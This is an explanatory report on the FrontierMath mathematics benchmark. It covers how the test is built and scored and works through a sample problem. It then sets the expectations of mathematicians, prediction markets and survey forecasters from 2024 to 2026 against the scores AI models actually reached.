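# Forecasts of FrontierMath Scores and What AI Models Went On to Score, 2024–2026

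## What is FrontierMath, and how is a score on it produced?

FrontierMath is a test of mathematical ability for AI models. The research institute Epoch AI launched it on 8 November 2024. Mathematicians wrote the problems specially for the test, Epoch keeps nearly all of them secret, and a computer program checks the answers. At launch the best models solved under 2% of the problems, and some of the mathematicians who had seen the harder ones expected AI models to take years to solve them.

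AI models took less than two years to solve most of the problems. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main set and 88% on a harder set that Epoch had added in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, which took the figures from Epoch's own runs. OpenAI's September 2026 launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 97.6% on the harder set and calls that set saturated, meaning that scores are so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates the best models.

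Forecasters made numerical predictions of this climb at several points. To judge those predictions, readers need to know something about how the test works, because the same model can get quite different FrontierMath scores depending on the version of the problem set, the software around the model and who runs the test. The forecasts discussed here concern the FrontierMath test whose problems all have known answers. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) later introduced a separate benchmark of 68 unsolved research problems, on which a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra scored 3%.

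### The problems and their authors

More than 60 mathematicians contributed to FrontierMath, including professors, Fields medallists and people who write questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for school students. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) wrote in *FrontierMath*, Epoch's launch announcement, that a typical problem takes a specialist hours or days. The subjects range from computational number theory to algebraic geometry and category theory.

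Other mathematicians then reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. Epoch gave a random subsample a second review and found errors in about 1 problem in 20, which Besiroglu and colleagues compared to the error rates of other major machine-learning benchmarks. This estimate was far too low. A corrected version of the benchmark, released on 12 June 2026, addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

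Epoch has published only twelve of the problems, because AI models learn from public text and may have seen a published problem together with its solution. A right answer then shows memory more than skill. OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to a large part of the rest, but outsiders cannot read the unpublished problems to judge how hard they are. In the early 2025 LessWrong essay *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a former IMO silver medallist wrote of having no idea what to conclude about a model's mathematics if it scored 60%.

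### Answers that a program can check

The answer to each FrontierMath problem is a whole number, a matrix, or a formula written in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic algebra. A script compares the submitted answer with the known one. Research mathematicians mostly produce proofs, but FrontierMath doesn't use proofs as answers because grading them takes an expert's time.

This lets an author set problems that require specialised knowledge and long calculation, both of which IMO problems avoid, as the olympiad expert Evan Chen explained in remarks quoted by eWeek. Chen compared the design to programming contests, where contestants implement an algorithm instead of writing a proof.

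FrontierMath grades only final answers, which could reward guessing, so Epoch required the problems to be "guessproof". Answers are large numbers or complicated objects, and someone who has not done the mathematics should have less than a 1% chance of guessing the right one. Reviewers checked each problem for shortcuts as well as for the chance of a lucky guess. However, one contributor, commenting under *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, treated the rule as a central constraint when writing problems but thought that the problems as a whole "vary greatly in guessability".

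### A sample problem, worked through

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* gives five samples with full solutions, one from each fifth of the difficulty range. The easiest asks for the number of nonzero points on the curve

x³y + y³z + z³x = 0

over the finite field with 5¹⁸ elements, up to scaling. A finite field is a number system with finitely many elements in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division all work; this one has about 3.8 trillion. "Up to scaling" means that a triple (x, y, z) and any multiple of it count as one point.

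Epoch's counting program essentially sets z to 1 and tries every pair of x and y. Here that would mean 5³⁶ pairs, or about 10²⁵, which is far too many to check. The program finishes quickly on small fields, though, and finds 6, 26 and 126 points over the fields with 5, 25 and 125 elements.

The pattern looks obvious: the size of the field plus one. A solver who trusts it will answer 5¹⁸ + 1 and be wrong.

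The way through is a classical theorem, part of what mathematicians call the Weil conjectures. This curve is smooth and has genus 3 (genus is a measure of a curve's complexity), and for such a curve the number of points over the field with 5ⁿ elements is

Nₙ = 5ⁿ + 1 − (α₁ⁿ + α₂ⁿ + … + α₆ⁿ),

where the six α's are fixed complex numbers of absolute value √5 that come in conjugate pairs. The three small counts are exactly 5ⁿ + 1, so the bracket is zero for n = 1, 2 and 3. Because the α's come in pairs whose product is 5, there are really only three unknowns, and three equations pin them down. The α's turn out to be the six solutions of α⁶ = −125.

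The rest is arithmetic. Each α¹⁸ equals (−125)³, which is −5⁹. Six of them add up to −6·5⁹, and subtracting a negative number adds it back:

N₁₈ = 5¹⁸ + 6·5⁹ + 1 = 3,814,708,984,376.

The simple pattern holds up to n = 5 and first breaks at n = 6, so even checking a few more small cases would not have revealed the error. The wrong guess differs from the right answer by about three parts in a million, and it gets no credit. However, the solver has to know the theorem and apply it correctly but doesn't have to prove anything.

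At the top of the range, a sample problem rated "high" involves computing a density to seven decimal places. Roughly, this density is the share of primes p for which 2 must be multiplied by itself more times than 3 before the result leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p. The published solution uses several lemmas from algebraic number theory, explicit error bounds and a C++ program.

### Tiers and versions

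At launch, about 25% of the problems in FrontierMath's base set were at olympiad or undergraduate level (Tier 1), about 50% at graduate level (Tier 2) and about 25% at research level (Tier 3). A model's overall score on the base set therefore does not show which levels of problem it solved.

In mid-2025 Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 problems that professional mathematicians wrote as short research projects. They can take experts weeks, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. Epoch has since changed its labels slightly, and *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* now describes the upper end of the base set as exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student and reserves "research-level" for Tier 4.

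Scores normally leave out the public samples. The corrected version is also slightly smaller than the original, because Epoch removed twelve of the problems it had found faulty and repaired the rest.

| Version | Set | Problems | Public | Used for scores | Value of one problem, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 10 | 290 | 0.34 |
| Original | Tier 4 | 50 | 2 | 48 | 2.08 |
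| Corrected | Tiers 1–3 | 295 | 10 | 285 | 0.35 |
| Corrected | Tier 4 | 43 | 2 | 41 | 2.44 |

The last column helps in interpreting Tier 4 results because the tier has so few problems. OpenAI's 97.6% means 40 of 41 problems solved, and a five-point gap between two models is a difference of two problems.

### One scored attempt

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* includes the full instructions that a model receives, which describe two tools. One runs Python code for up to 30 seconds per call, with the standard library and eight mathematical packages. It saves nothing between calls, so the model has to redefine anything it needs. The other tool submits the final answer, and the model may use it whenever it is confident.

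The attempt also has a limit on tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Once the conversation reaches 660,000 tokens, counting both input and output, the model must submit an answer in its next message. The conversation ends at 1,000,000 tokens, even if the model has not submitted an answer.

The model submits a small Python function named answer(), which takes no input and returns the result. For the curve above, its body could be the single line `return 5**18 + 6*5**9 + 1`. The function may run for up to 30 seconds. A correct result earns 1 point, and a wrong or missing one earns 0, even if the model's only mistake was in the last line of a long calculation.

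The score is the share of problems a model solves. For a share p of n problems, the standard error from sampling is about √(p(1 − p)/n). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 38% on the 290 scored problems of the base set, with a standard error of 3 points, and at 19% on the 48 of Tier 4, with a standard error of 6 points.

Technical problems and settings also affect scores. In the same Gemini 3 Pro run on the base set, ten problems never completed because of errors in the connection to the model. Epoch marked them wrong after at least ten retries each, which could have lowered the model's score by up to three points. In November 2025 Epoch raised the token budget tenfold because models were increasingly hitting the old limit, but it re-ran only some recent models under the new one.

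A model's scaffold is the software around it, including the tools, prompts and limits on computation. Epoch's current scaffold differs from the one it used at launch. OpenAI tested its models o3 and o3-mini with yet another setup, and Epoch took no part in those runs. A FrontierMath score is therefore hard to interpret if the tester isn't named, and so is a forecast of one.

### One try or several

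A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each problem. Pass@1 is the share of problems it solves in a single attempt, and pass@k is the share it solves at least once in k attempts.

OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro shows how pass@1 and pass@2 can differ. In October 2025 Epoch AI had results from two runs of the model on the 48 scored problems of Tier 4, one through the ordinary web app and one on Epoch's own scaffold. Each run solved six problems, a pass@1 of 13%. Four of the six were the same in both runs, and each run solved two that the other did not, so together they solved eight, a pass@2 of 17%.

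Extra attempts help a model more when its successes are spread across many problems. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model with a 10% chance on every problem has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@10 of about 65%, while a model that always solves the same tenth of the problems and always fails the rest scores 10% on both.

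Real models fall somewhere in between. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports a pass@10 of 38% on Tier 4 for GPT-5.4 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting. The more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro also scored 38% in the evaluation that set the record.

Pass@k is a generous measure because it counts one right answer among ten as a success, even if the model could not have told which of the ten was right. It also weakens the guessproof rule, since a 1% chance of guessing correctly grows to nearly 10% over ten independent tries. Pass@1 is fairer for most purposes, and a forecasting question that does not specify which measure it uses risks a dispute over how it should resolve.

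### The scores at launch

For FrontierMath's launch, Besiroglu and colleagues tested six leading models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models had ample time and could write and run Python code, look at the results and try again. None solved more than 2% of the problems.

By late 2024, top models scored over 90% on standard mathematics tests such as GSM8K, which consists of primary-school word problems, and MATH, which consists of problems from high-school competitions. Both tests had once looked difficult for language models, but they were now of little use for measuring the best ones. Those models scored close to zero on FrontierMath, so it had room to measure further progress.

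The gap of some 90 points was real, but difficulty may not explain all of it. FrontierMath problems were harder, but they were also new to the models, whereas GSM8K and MATH had been public for years. Because marking was all-or-nothing, a score near zero also does not show how close the models came to correct answers. Six models that each fell one step short on most problems would have scored the same as six that were nowhere near a solution.

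### How a forecast is stated and judged

A forecast of a score usually consists of a median and a range. If a forecaster thinks the best FrontierMath score at the end of next year is equally likely to be above or below 40%, and 80% likely to fall between 20% and 65%, then 40% is the forecaster's median and 20–65% is the 80% interval. When many people answer the same question, the median forecast is the value with half of their answers above it and half below.

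A result of 70% would fall outside that interval. A single miss is weak evidence of poor calibration, since a well-calibrated forecaster should miss one time in five. If most results fall outside their intervals, the intervals were too narrow. Width also matters because an interval from 0 to 100% would never miss but would be uninformative.

Other questions have a yes-or-no answer, such as whether any model will pass 50% by a certain date. On a prediction market, people trade contracts on the outcome. If a contract that pays $1 for "yes" sells for 30 cents, traders read the price as a probability of about 30%.

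Someone then has to resolve the forecasting question, which means deciding how it came out under rules that should be written in advance. For FrontierMath, those rules have to specify whether a laboratory's own score counts or only Epoch's, which problem set applies, and how many attempts the model gets. Vague wording on any of these can change the outcome from "no" to "yes" even when the models' abilities haven't changed.

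The usual measure for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% scores (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 if the event happens and 0.3² = 0.09 if it does not. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, so a forecaster whose average is above 0.25 would have done better by answering 50% to every question.

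## What did the mathematicians consulted at launch expect?

Most of the mathematicians whom Epoch AI consulted thought that AI models would be unable to solve FrontierMath's hardest problems for years, but hardly any of them gave a number. The best-known remarks come from the Fields Medal winners Terence Tao, Timothy Gowers and Richard Borcherds, and from the olympiad expert Evan Chen.

The mathematicians commented on how hard the problems looked, how long AI would fail to solve them, and when AI would do mathematical research without people. Readers often confused these subjects. A model may be able to solve a problem that baffles a Fields medallist from another field, so how hard a problem looks is weak evidence of when AI will solve it.

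### How hard the problems looked

Tao and Gowers reviewed some of the problems, and Besiroglu and colleagues included both men's impressions in the launch announcement. Tao called the problems "extremely challenging". Gowers said they were not really in his area and "all looked like things I had no idea how to solve". He thought they were at a different level of difficulty from IMO problems.

Gowers's comment partly reflects how far the problems were from his own specialism. Language models train on text from nearly every field, so that distance may matter less to them. But Tao said, in interviews that Epoch AI published with the four mathematicians, that in many research areas the relevant ideas appear in only about a dozen papers, which gives a model little to learn from.

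In a blog post of 10 November 2024, Chen compared FrontierMath with olympiad problems, writing that it drops the olympiad's limits on calculation and specialised knowledge but keeps its demand for a new idea. Chen also thought the organisers were "pretty ruthless" in rejecting problems whose answers a solver could guess by extending a pattern. Extending a pattern is the trap in the finite-field sample. The post contains no forecast, and Chen advised readers to judge the difficulty for themselves from the sample problems.

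*Punctuated equilibria* (2024), a newsletter post by Noetic Engines, also quotes Gowers as thinking that "getting even one question right would be well beyond what we can do now". Neither the launch announcement nor Epoch's interview article contains this sentence, so its wording is less certain than that of the other remarks.

Gowers's remark is plausible only for the harder problems he had looked at, and it was already false for the test as a whole at launch. Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills* reports scores of 2% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1% for o1-preview, o1-mini and GPT-4o, and zero for xAI's Grok-2 Beta. The journal Science reported that the run used about 150 questions, so 2% is about three correct answers. At least one of the solved problems required little mathematics, because a few simple simulations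 were enough to guess the answer.

### How long AI would fail at them

Tao's most quoted forecast, "I think they will resist AIs for several years at least," isn't in the launch announcement. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024) and The Obsolete Newsletter's *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress* both printed it on the day OpenAI announced o3, with the same ellipsis joining it to "extremely challenging". They probably copied it from one place, so they count as a single report. A summary that AI World published in July 2025 quotes a shortened version and cites Epoch, which suggests that the sentence came from Epoch's material.

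In his longer comment in the launch announcement, Tao said that without a real expert in the field, "basically the only way to solve" the problems "in the near term" was to use a semi-expert, such as a graduate student in a neighbouring field. That person might work with a modern AI model and "lots of other algebra packages" (software that manipulates formulas).

So Tao expected AI to be of some use on these problems, as one of a person's tools. FrontierMath scores test only part of this view, because they measure whether a model solves a problem by itself, not whether a graduate student using the model would have solved it.

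Tao gave one reason for the doubt in his interview with Epoch. He said AI models could suggest plausible strategies for a hard problem but were bad at learning from failed attempts, partly because mathematicians "only publish our best proofs of our best theorems". A model trained on their papers therefore sees very few failed attempts, whereas graduate students make many and get an expert's comments on them.

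Epoch's article listed several ways around this problem. The mathematicians suggested recording people as they correct their mistakes, or generating large amounts of practice material with software that checks proofs. Epoch added reinforcement learning, which none of them had mentioned. In this method, a model makes many attempts, and training strengthens the reasoning that earns a reward, for example by reaching a correct answer. OpenAI had already used it for o1, and Epoch noted that it helps models find and fix their own mistakes. If it worked well enough, models could learn from failure without human teachers, and Tao's reason for expecting slow progress would be much weaker. Epoch left open whether any of these methods would be enough.

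### Which problems they had seen

Besiroglu and colleagues introduced the two medallists' comments by saying that the medallists had reviewed "some of the research-level problems", which made up only about a quarter of the test. In *AI Models Are Getting Smarter. New Tests Are Racing to Catch Up* (Pillay, 2024), Besiroglu said that an "extremely gifted" high-school student could in theory solve problems in the easiest quarter.

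The announcement does not identify the problems that Tao and Gowers reviewed or give their number. Tao also wrote problems for the benchmark. In a discussion that Ivan Eric (2024) opened on the community chat site for Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, one participant quoted the FrontierMath paper's thanks to Tao for "contributing several problems". Borcherds and Chen spoke to Epoch about AI and mathematics in general, and in the published interviews neither estimated when AI would be able to solve the FrontierMath problems.

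Journalists and bloggers soon dropped the restriction to research-level problems. Live Science described Tao's comment as coming from a review of "the problems". Slashdot's *AI Systems Solve Just 2% of Advanced Maths Problems in New Benchmark Test* called the whole benchmark "research-level". Noetic Engines went furthest, writing that both medallists had "insisted" that the questions would remain out of reach for at least a few years, although the remark it quoted from Gowers contains no timeframe. The mistake was easy to make because Epoch's announcement placed the quotations directly after a sentence about how long FrontierMath problems in general take specialists.

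Corrections spread only in late December, when o3's result led people to recheck the details. Interconnects noted that the medallists were "commenting on the hardest parts of the benchmark". In the Lean discussion, Jason Rute made the same point, citing Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer. The forum post *o3* had called the problems "really hard", but an update to it said that "most of them are not as hard as I thought".

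The announcement of 8 November already included the words "research-level", so Epoch did not narrow the claim after a model had done well.

Tao's remark applied only to the hardest quarter of the problems. A model that solved none of those but all the others would score about 75%, so the remark is compatible with any overall score up to roughly that level. Anyone who read it as a forecast for the whole test would have expected scores to stay near zero for years.

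### When AI would do research on its own

Epoch also asked the four mathematicians when AI might automate most mathematical research, which it defined as discovering and proving new theorems without human oversight. This differs from solving FrontierMath problems, which have precise questions and known answers, because researchers have to choose questions worth asking and prove their results. Epoch acknowledged in its article that solving the benchmark's problems was "not quite the same as constructing original proofs".

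All four thought full automation was possible in principle, but only Borcherds offered a date. He reasoned that AI would overtake humans at research "not in the next year, and almost certainly in the next 100 years", so he guessed "about ten years or so".

The ten-year figure is rough. It is the middle of Borcherds's range of one to a hundred years in multiples, since it is ten times the low end and a tenth of the high end. It is better read as "nearer ten years than one or a hundred" than as a prediction for 2034.

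Borcherds dismissed claims that AI would never do certain kinds of mathematics because it lacked understanding. Strong chess players had made similar claims about computers twenty or thirty years earlier, expecting progress to stall, but the computers kept improving. Borcherds expected people and AI to produce proofs together for only a short time, after which human intervention would make the results worse.

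Tao expected the period of joint work to matter more. Tao did not expect AI to do research unassisted within three to four years ("I don't see that happening"), because mathematicians would first need a lot of experience working with AI. Tao agreed that full automation might be possible within a decade, but only with investment on the scale of a "Manhattan project". Tao and Borcherds thus both considered ten years possible but disagreed about how much would have to happen first.

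Gowers expected AI to eventually do everything a human mathematician does, but gave no date. He had recently underestimated the technology. He described Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, part of a system that reached silver-medal standard on IMO problems in July 2024, as "well beyond what I thought was state of the art".

In the interviews, Tao and Borcherds also made nearer-term predictions about formalising proofs, which means translating them into a language in which a computer can check every step. Tao thought that within about five years a mathematician might explain a proof to an AI assistant, which would help to formalise it. Borcherds thought AI was already "pretty close" to being able to formalise a great deal of human mathematics. Both remarks are about proofs that people have already found, so they imply little about whether a model could find an answer to a FrontierMath problem.

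### What other mathematicians thought

In December 2024 Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, told Science that AI was "a long way away from being able to do those questions", but added, "I've been wrong before". He also said that a system able to "ace that database" would mean "game over for mathematicians". He was treating a high FrontierMath score as a sign that AI can replace researchers, which Epoch avoided doing in its own article.

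Science reported that experts thought models would catch up with the benchmark "sooner or later". Glazer expected machines to beat it within a lifetime. Other mathematicians in the article talked more about the profession than the test. Maia Fraser of the University of Ottawa thought AI outclassing human experts was "not that far off", and wanted mathematicians to decide beforehand who would have access to such tools. Jeremy Avigad of Carnegie Mellon University saw AI as a tool for asking harder questions.

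*Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), a retrospective, includes an account of writing problems for FrontierMath. It recalls a feeling at the launch that the test "would be safe for years" and that models would not exceed 5%. This is a much stronger claim than Tao's, because a model that scored no more than 5% would have to fail most of the olympiad and undergraduate problems too, only months after AlphaProof's silver-medal result.

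The recollection is weak evidence of what people expected, though. It was written two years later, places the launch in December 2024 instead of November, and does not attribute the 5% to anyone. A writer who knows how fast scores rose may remember people as more confident than they were.

In the Lean discussion on 10 November, two days after the launch, Auguste Poiroux made a more specific prediction in the opposite direction, arguing that Epoch's test had understated what the models could do. Each model had one attempt per problem and a limit of 10,000 tokens. According to Poiroux, the FrontierMath paper showed Claude, Grok and GPT-4o reaching that limit in more than 45% of their answers. Poiroux expected a higher limit to improve every model's score, and the o1 models' scores most of all, because those models write out long chains of reasoning before answering.

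Besiroglu and colleagues had described the thinking time as ample. Epoch's current limit of 1,000,000 tokens is 100 times the original limit, which supports Poiroux's view that the original was tight. Tao and Gowers had commented on the problems, while Poiroux looked at how Epoch ran the models. Low scores could rise because models got better at mathematics or, potentially much sooner, because testers allowed them more computation.

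### The remarks as claims that could be checked

Scoring a forecast requires an event, a date and a probability, and none of the mathematicians' remarks included all three. The table restates the main remarks as checkable claims and lists what the checker has to supply.

| Speaker | Remark | A version that could be checked | What the remark leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tao | The problems will resist AI for "several years at least" | No model working alone solves half of the research-level problems before November 2027 | The share of problems, the length of "several years" |
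| Tao | Without an expert, near-term solutions need a semi-expert, perhaps with AI and algebra software | No model working alone solves any of the problems Tao reviewed before November 2025 | The length of "near term", the list of problems |
| Tao | No unassisted research within three to four years | No AI system finds and proves publishable theorems without human help before late 2028 | What counts as research and as help |
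| Gowers | One right answer is well beyond current systems | No model available in November 2024 can solve any problem that Gowers reviewed | The list of problems, the number of attempts |
| Borcherds | AI overtakes humans at research in "about ten years or so" | AI overtakes humans between 2029 and 2039 | The width of the range, a measure of "overtake" |
| Borcherds | This will not happen "in the next year" | AI has not overtaken humans at research by late 2025 | A measure of "overtake" |
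| Poiroux | A higher token limit would raise scores | The launch models score higher when Epoch reruns them with more tokens | The new limit, the size of the rise |

Several other remarks are too vague to score. Buzzard's "a long way away" gives neither a date nor the number of problems a model would have to solve. "Sooner or later" has no deadline, so it could never turn out false. *Calabi-Yau at 50* gives a clear number, 5%, but no deadline. Gowers's "no idea how to solve" describes an impression rather than making a prediction.

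Tao's "several years" can be scored, but the result depends heavily on the time period and the share of solved problems chosen for the test. The table counts the claim as wrong if models solved half of the research-level problems within three years. The claim would fail much more easily if one solved problem were enough, and it could hold despite long progress if the threshold were 90%.

Tao gave no probability, so the checker would also have to choose one for "I think". At 80%, a failed forecast would get a Brier score of 0.64, a bad miss. At 60%, it would get 0.36, a moderate one. If the claim held, the scores would be 0.04 and 0.16.

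The claim fails as soon as one model passes the threshold, but nobody can confirm it until the period is over. Gowers's remark about a single right answer concerns the models of November 2024, so Epoch could check it now against the results of its launch tests, if it kept a list of the problems it showed him.

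## What did the benchmark's makers and forecasters expect at launch?

Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote Epoch AI's launch announcement, gave a median forecast of 25% for the best FrontierMath score by the end of 2025, with an 80% interval of 14–60%. Some prediction-market traders were more optimistic and thought a model would probably pass 85% before 2028. Besiroglu and these traders expected much faster progress than the mathematicians' remarks suggested. Forecasters in the largest survey were more cautious, at least until OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024.

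### Besiroglu's forecast

The best models scored 2% at launch, so Besiroglu's median implied a twelvefold rise in about 14 months. The interval extends 11 points below the median and 35 points above it, so Besiroglu thought a large upward surprise was more likely than a large downward one. If, as is usual, the 80% interval left a 10% chance on each side, Besiroglu saw only a 10% chance that the best score would be below 14%, seven times the best score at launch.

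Besiroglu's forecast is consistent with Tao's remark about the research-level problems, since a model could score 60% without solving any of them. But it conflicts with the feeling, recalled in *Calabi-Yau at 50*, that models would not exceed 5%.

The forecast stops at the end of 2025, but a simple model can extend it. Benchmark scores often follow an S-curve, rising slowly near 0%, quickly in the middle and slowly again near 100%. The simplest S-curve becomes a straight line when the score p is converted to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). A rise from 2% to 25% adds 2.79 to the log-odds, and adding another 2.79 gives a score of about 84%. So if the score takes 14 months to rise from 2% to 25%, it reaches 85% about 28 months after it was at 2%.

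| Best score at the end of 2025 | Place in Besiroglu's forecast | When the same curve reaches 85% |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | Bottom of the 80% interval | December 2027 |
| 25% | Median | February 2027 |
| 60% | Top of the 80% interval | May 2026 |

These dates are an extrapolation, and Besiroglu did not forecast them. The curve depends on the assumptions that models will work through the hard problems as steadily as the easy ones, which Tao doubted, and that nearly all the reference answers are right. Anyone who accepted both assumptions and Besiroglu's median would have expected a score of 85% before 2028.

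### Manifold's prices before o3

Manifold is a prediction market where people mostly trade in a play currency called mana. The forecaster Matthew Barnett opened a market there on exactly this threshold, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2028?* It resolves to "yes" if someone credibly reports, even in a blog post, an average accuracy above 85.0% for any fully automated method before 1 January 2028, Pacific Time. Barnett kept the right to rule out invalid results, such as those of a model trained on the test problems.

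One commenter put this market's price at 62% around the launch. That figure is second-hand, and prices from related markets in the following weeks make it look high. A trader called Bayesian copied Barnett's question but set the deadline one year earlier, in Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* In another Manifold market, *By when will AI score >= 80% on FrontierMath*, traders in mid-December gave a 5% chance that AI would first reach 80% in 2025, 15% in 2026, 22% in 2027 and 27% in 2028. The table shows the cumulative chance by the end of each year.

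| Event | Date of price | Traders | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 85% before 2028 | Around launch | Not reported | 62% (commenter's figure) |
| Above 85% before 2027 | 30 November 2024 | 48 | 31% |
| Above 85% before 2027 | 16 December 2024 | 49 | 29% |
| At least 80% by the end of 2025 | 15 December 2024 | 31 | 5% |
| At least 80% by the end of 2026 | 15 December 2024 | 31 | 20% |
| At least 80% by the end of 2027 | 15 December 2024 | 31 | 42% |
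| At least 80% by the end of 2028 | 15 December 2024 | 31 | 69% |

These prices are inconsistent. Any model that scores above 85% has also scored at least 80%, so the lower threshold should never have the lower probability. But in mid-December, traders gave a 29% chance that a model would score above 85% before 2027, and only a 20% chance that one would score at least 80% by the same deadline. The gap is wider for the end of 2027, at 62% for the higher threshold and 42% for the lower, although the 62% is about five weeks older and opinion may have shifted.

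A trader who noticed the contradiction could have bought "yes" on 80% and "no" on 85% and expected a profit. In a busy market, such trades soon remove it. Differences in the rules explain little of the contradiction. The market on years required pass@1 but otherwise allowed any method except training on the test set.

A single trader could also keep a price from falling. On the before-2027 market, one trader offered to buy 25,000 mana's worth of "yes" at 30%, more than the total of about 14,000 mana traded in that market until then. While the offer stood, the price was unlikely to fall below 30%. By 16 December it had fallen to 29% with almost no new trading, so the trader had probably withdrawn the offer or let it expire.

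Some prediction-market probabilities were almost meaningless. In November 2024, five people had traded on Manifold's *What will be true of the SOTA AI on the FrontierMath benchmark, before 2026?* ("SOTA" means state of the art). Their trades put a 45% chance on the leading system at the end of 2025 being based on symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules instead of a trained neural network. All six models that Epoch had just tested were neural networks. The probability was still near 50% because so few people had traded to move it.

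Bayesian also opened a Manifold market with a much lower threshold, *Will an AI achieve >30% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* It had drawn 34 traders when it resolved to "yes" on 31 January 2025, eleven months before the deadline, after OpenAI reported 32% for o3-mini.

### Metaculus

Metaculus is a forecasting site where users submit probabilities instead of trading. Its most popular question on the benchmark, *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, had 293 forecasters, many more than any Manifold market had before o3, and resolved to "no". But the question almost certainly opened too late to show what people expected at launch. Metaculus numbers its questions roughly in order, and a lower-numbered question about another test, Humanity's Last Exam, opened only on 18 March 2025. Users of the FrontierMath question also listed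 a recent score of 49% as a reason to raise the probability, and no model had scored that high in the launch period.

Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) opened on 4 December 2024. Two months later, it had only 15 forecasters, and their median forecast was 66%.

### Which scores would count

Barnett and Bayesian accepted almost any credible score. On 21 December, the day after the o3 announcement, Barnett clarified that a model could use unlimited computation. Bayesian ruled that scores from a laboratory's own scaffold were valid, and that only the original problems would count even if Epoch added harder ones later. The before-2027 market therefore excluded Tier 4, which was added months after the ruling.

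AI Digest, a publisher of explainers and demonstrations about AI, wrote much stricter rules for its survey of forecasts for 2025. Manifold used the same rules for its corresponding market, *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* The rules excluded pass@k, because mathematicians don't get to hand in several answers and have the best one counted. They also required that a model's computation cost no more than paying a human to do the same task equally well.

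The cost rule was hard to apply to o3. OpenAI's chart showed a lower figure of about 8% and a headline figure of about 25%, but OpenAI had not said what either run cost. Manifold user Eric Neyman asked how the question would resolve if it closed at the end of 2024, and guessed 5–10%. Eli Lifland, one of the survey's organisers, answered with an estimate comparing o3's cost with a human's at each score.

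Lifland guessed that o3 cost $20 per problem to reach 8% and $10,000 per problem to reach 25%. For people, the guesses were $200 per problem to reach 8% (about four hours of a graduate student's time) and $1,000 to reach 25% (about three days). Lifland assumed that scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of cost, so the lines for o3 and humans cross at about $450 per problem and a score of 16%. Above that score o3 cost more than a person, so 16% was the highest score that met the rule.

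Lifland then decided that Besiroglu's remark about o3's costs probably referred to the total, not the cost per problem. With new guesses for o3 of $7 and $1,200 and the same human figures, the crossing moved to about $920 and 24%.

The survey's revised baseline of 24% was an estimate, not a measured score. It came from rough guesses about the cost of o3 and of graduate students, and reinterpreting one remark had raised it by half. Under Barnett's rules, the same announcement counted as 25%.

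### The AI Digest survey

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025 and had 421 participants. AI Digest presented it as a way to record expectations before the year began, when people were arguing about whether AI progress was hitting a wall. Every question was optional. Answers were private by default, but good forecasters could appear on a leaderboard, under their own names if they wished.

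Of the 421 participants, 353 forecast the best performance that AI models would reach on FrontierMath by 31 December 2025, and 132 of those also gave a valid 80% interval, according to Epoch AI's later analysis. The median forecast was 40%.

That median combines forecasts made from two different starting points. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025), in *AI 2025 Forecasts*, report that the best score was 2% before o3, and that the survey page then showed 24% with a note that the figure was unconfirmed. Someone who answered 40% in early December was therefore predicting a twentyfold rise in a year, while the same answer in January meant a rise of about two-thirds. The median among people who answered before o3 was below 24%, so as a group they were slightly more cautious than Besiroglu.

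The respondents had also read the mathematicians' views in the organisers' background text. The organisers wrote that three Fields medallists and an olympiad coach considered the problems exceptionally challenging. They also quoted Tao's comment about experts and semi-experts but didn't mention that he had been talking about research-level problems, so respondents may have thought the whole test was harder than it was.

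However, the organisers expected o1-preview to improve significantly on its launch score of 1% if Epoch tested it more thoroughly. They based this on a test in which Epoch gave models five attempts at each of four problems, and o1-preview solved some of them more reliably than the other models.

### Who the forecasters were

AI Digest recruited mainly through its posts on X, its newsletter and the organisers' own networks. Binksmith and colleagues noted that well-known participants such as Ajeya Cotra, Ryan Greenblatt and Peter Wildeford shared their forecasts, which may have brought in some of their followers. Others passed the survey on, including Jonas_, whose *Predict 2025 AI capabilities by Sunday*, posted shortly before the deadline, invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to take part. Many of that forum's users consider AI risk a major concern.

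Epoch AI found that about 73% of the participants had some professional or academic experience in AI, and 80% of those had five years or less. Half expected "High-Level Machine Intelligence" by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040. The survey defined the term as AI that does every cognitive task better and more cheaply than human workers. Three-quarters of the participants saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

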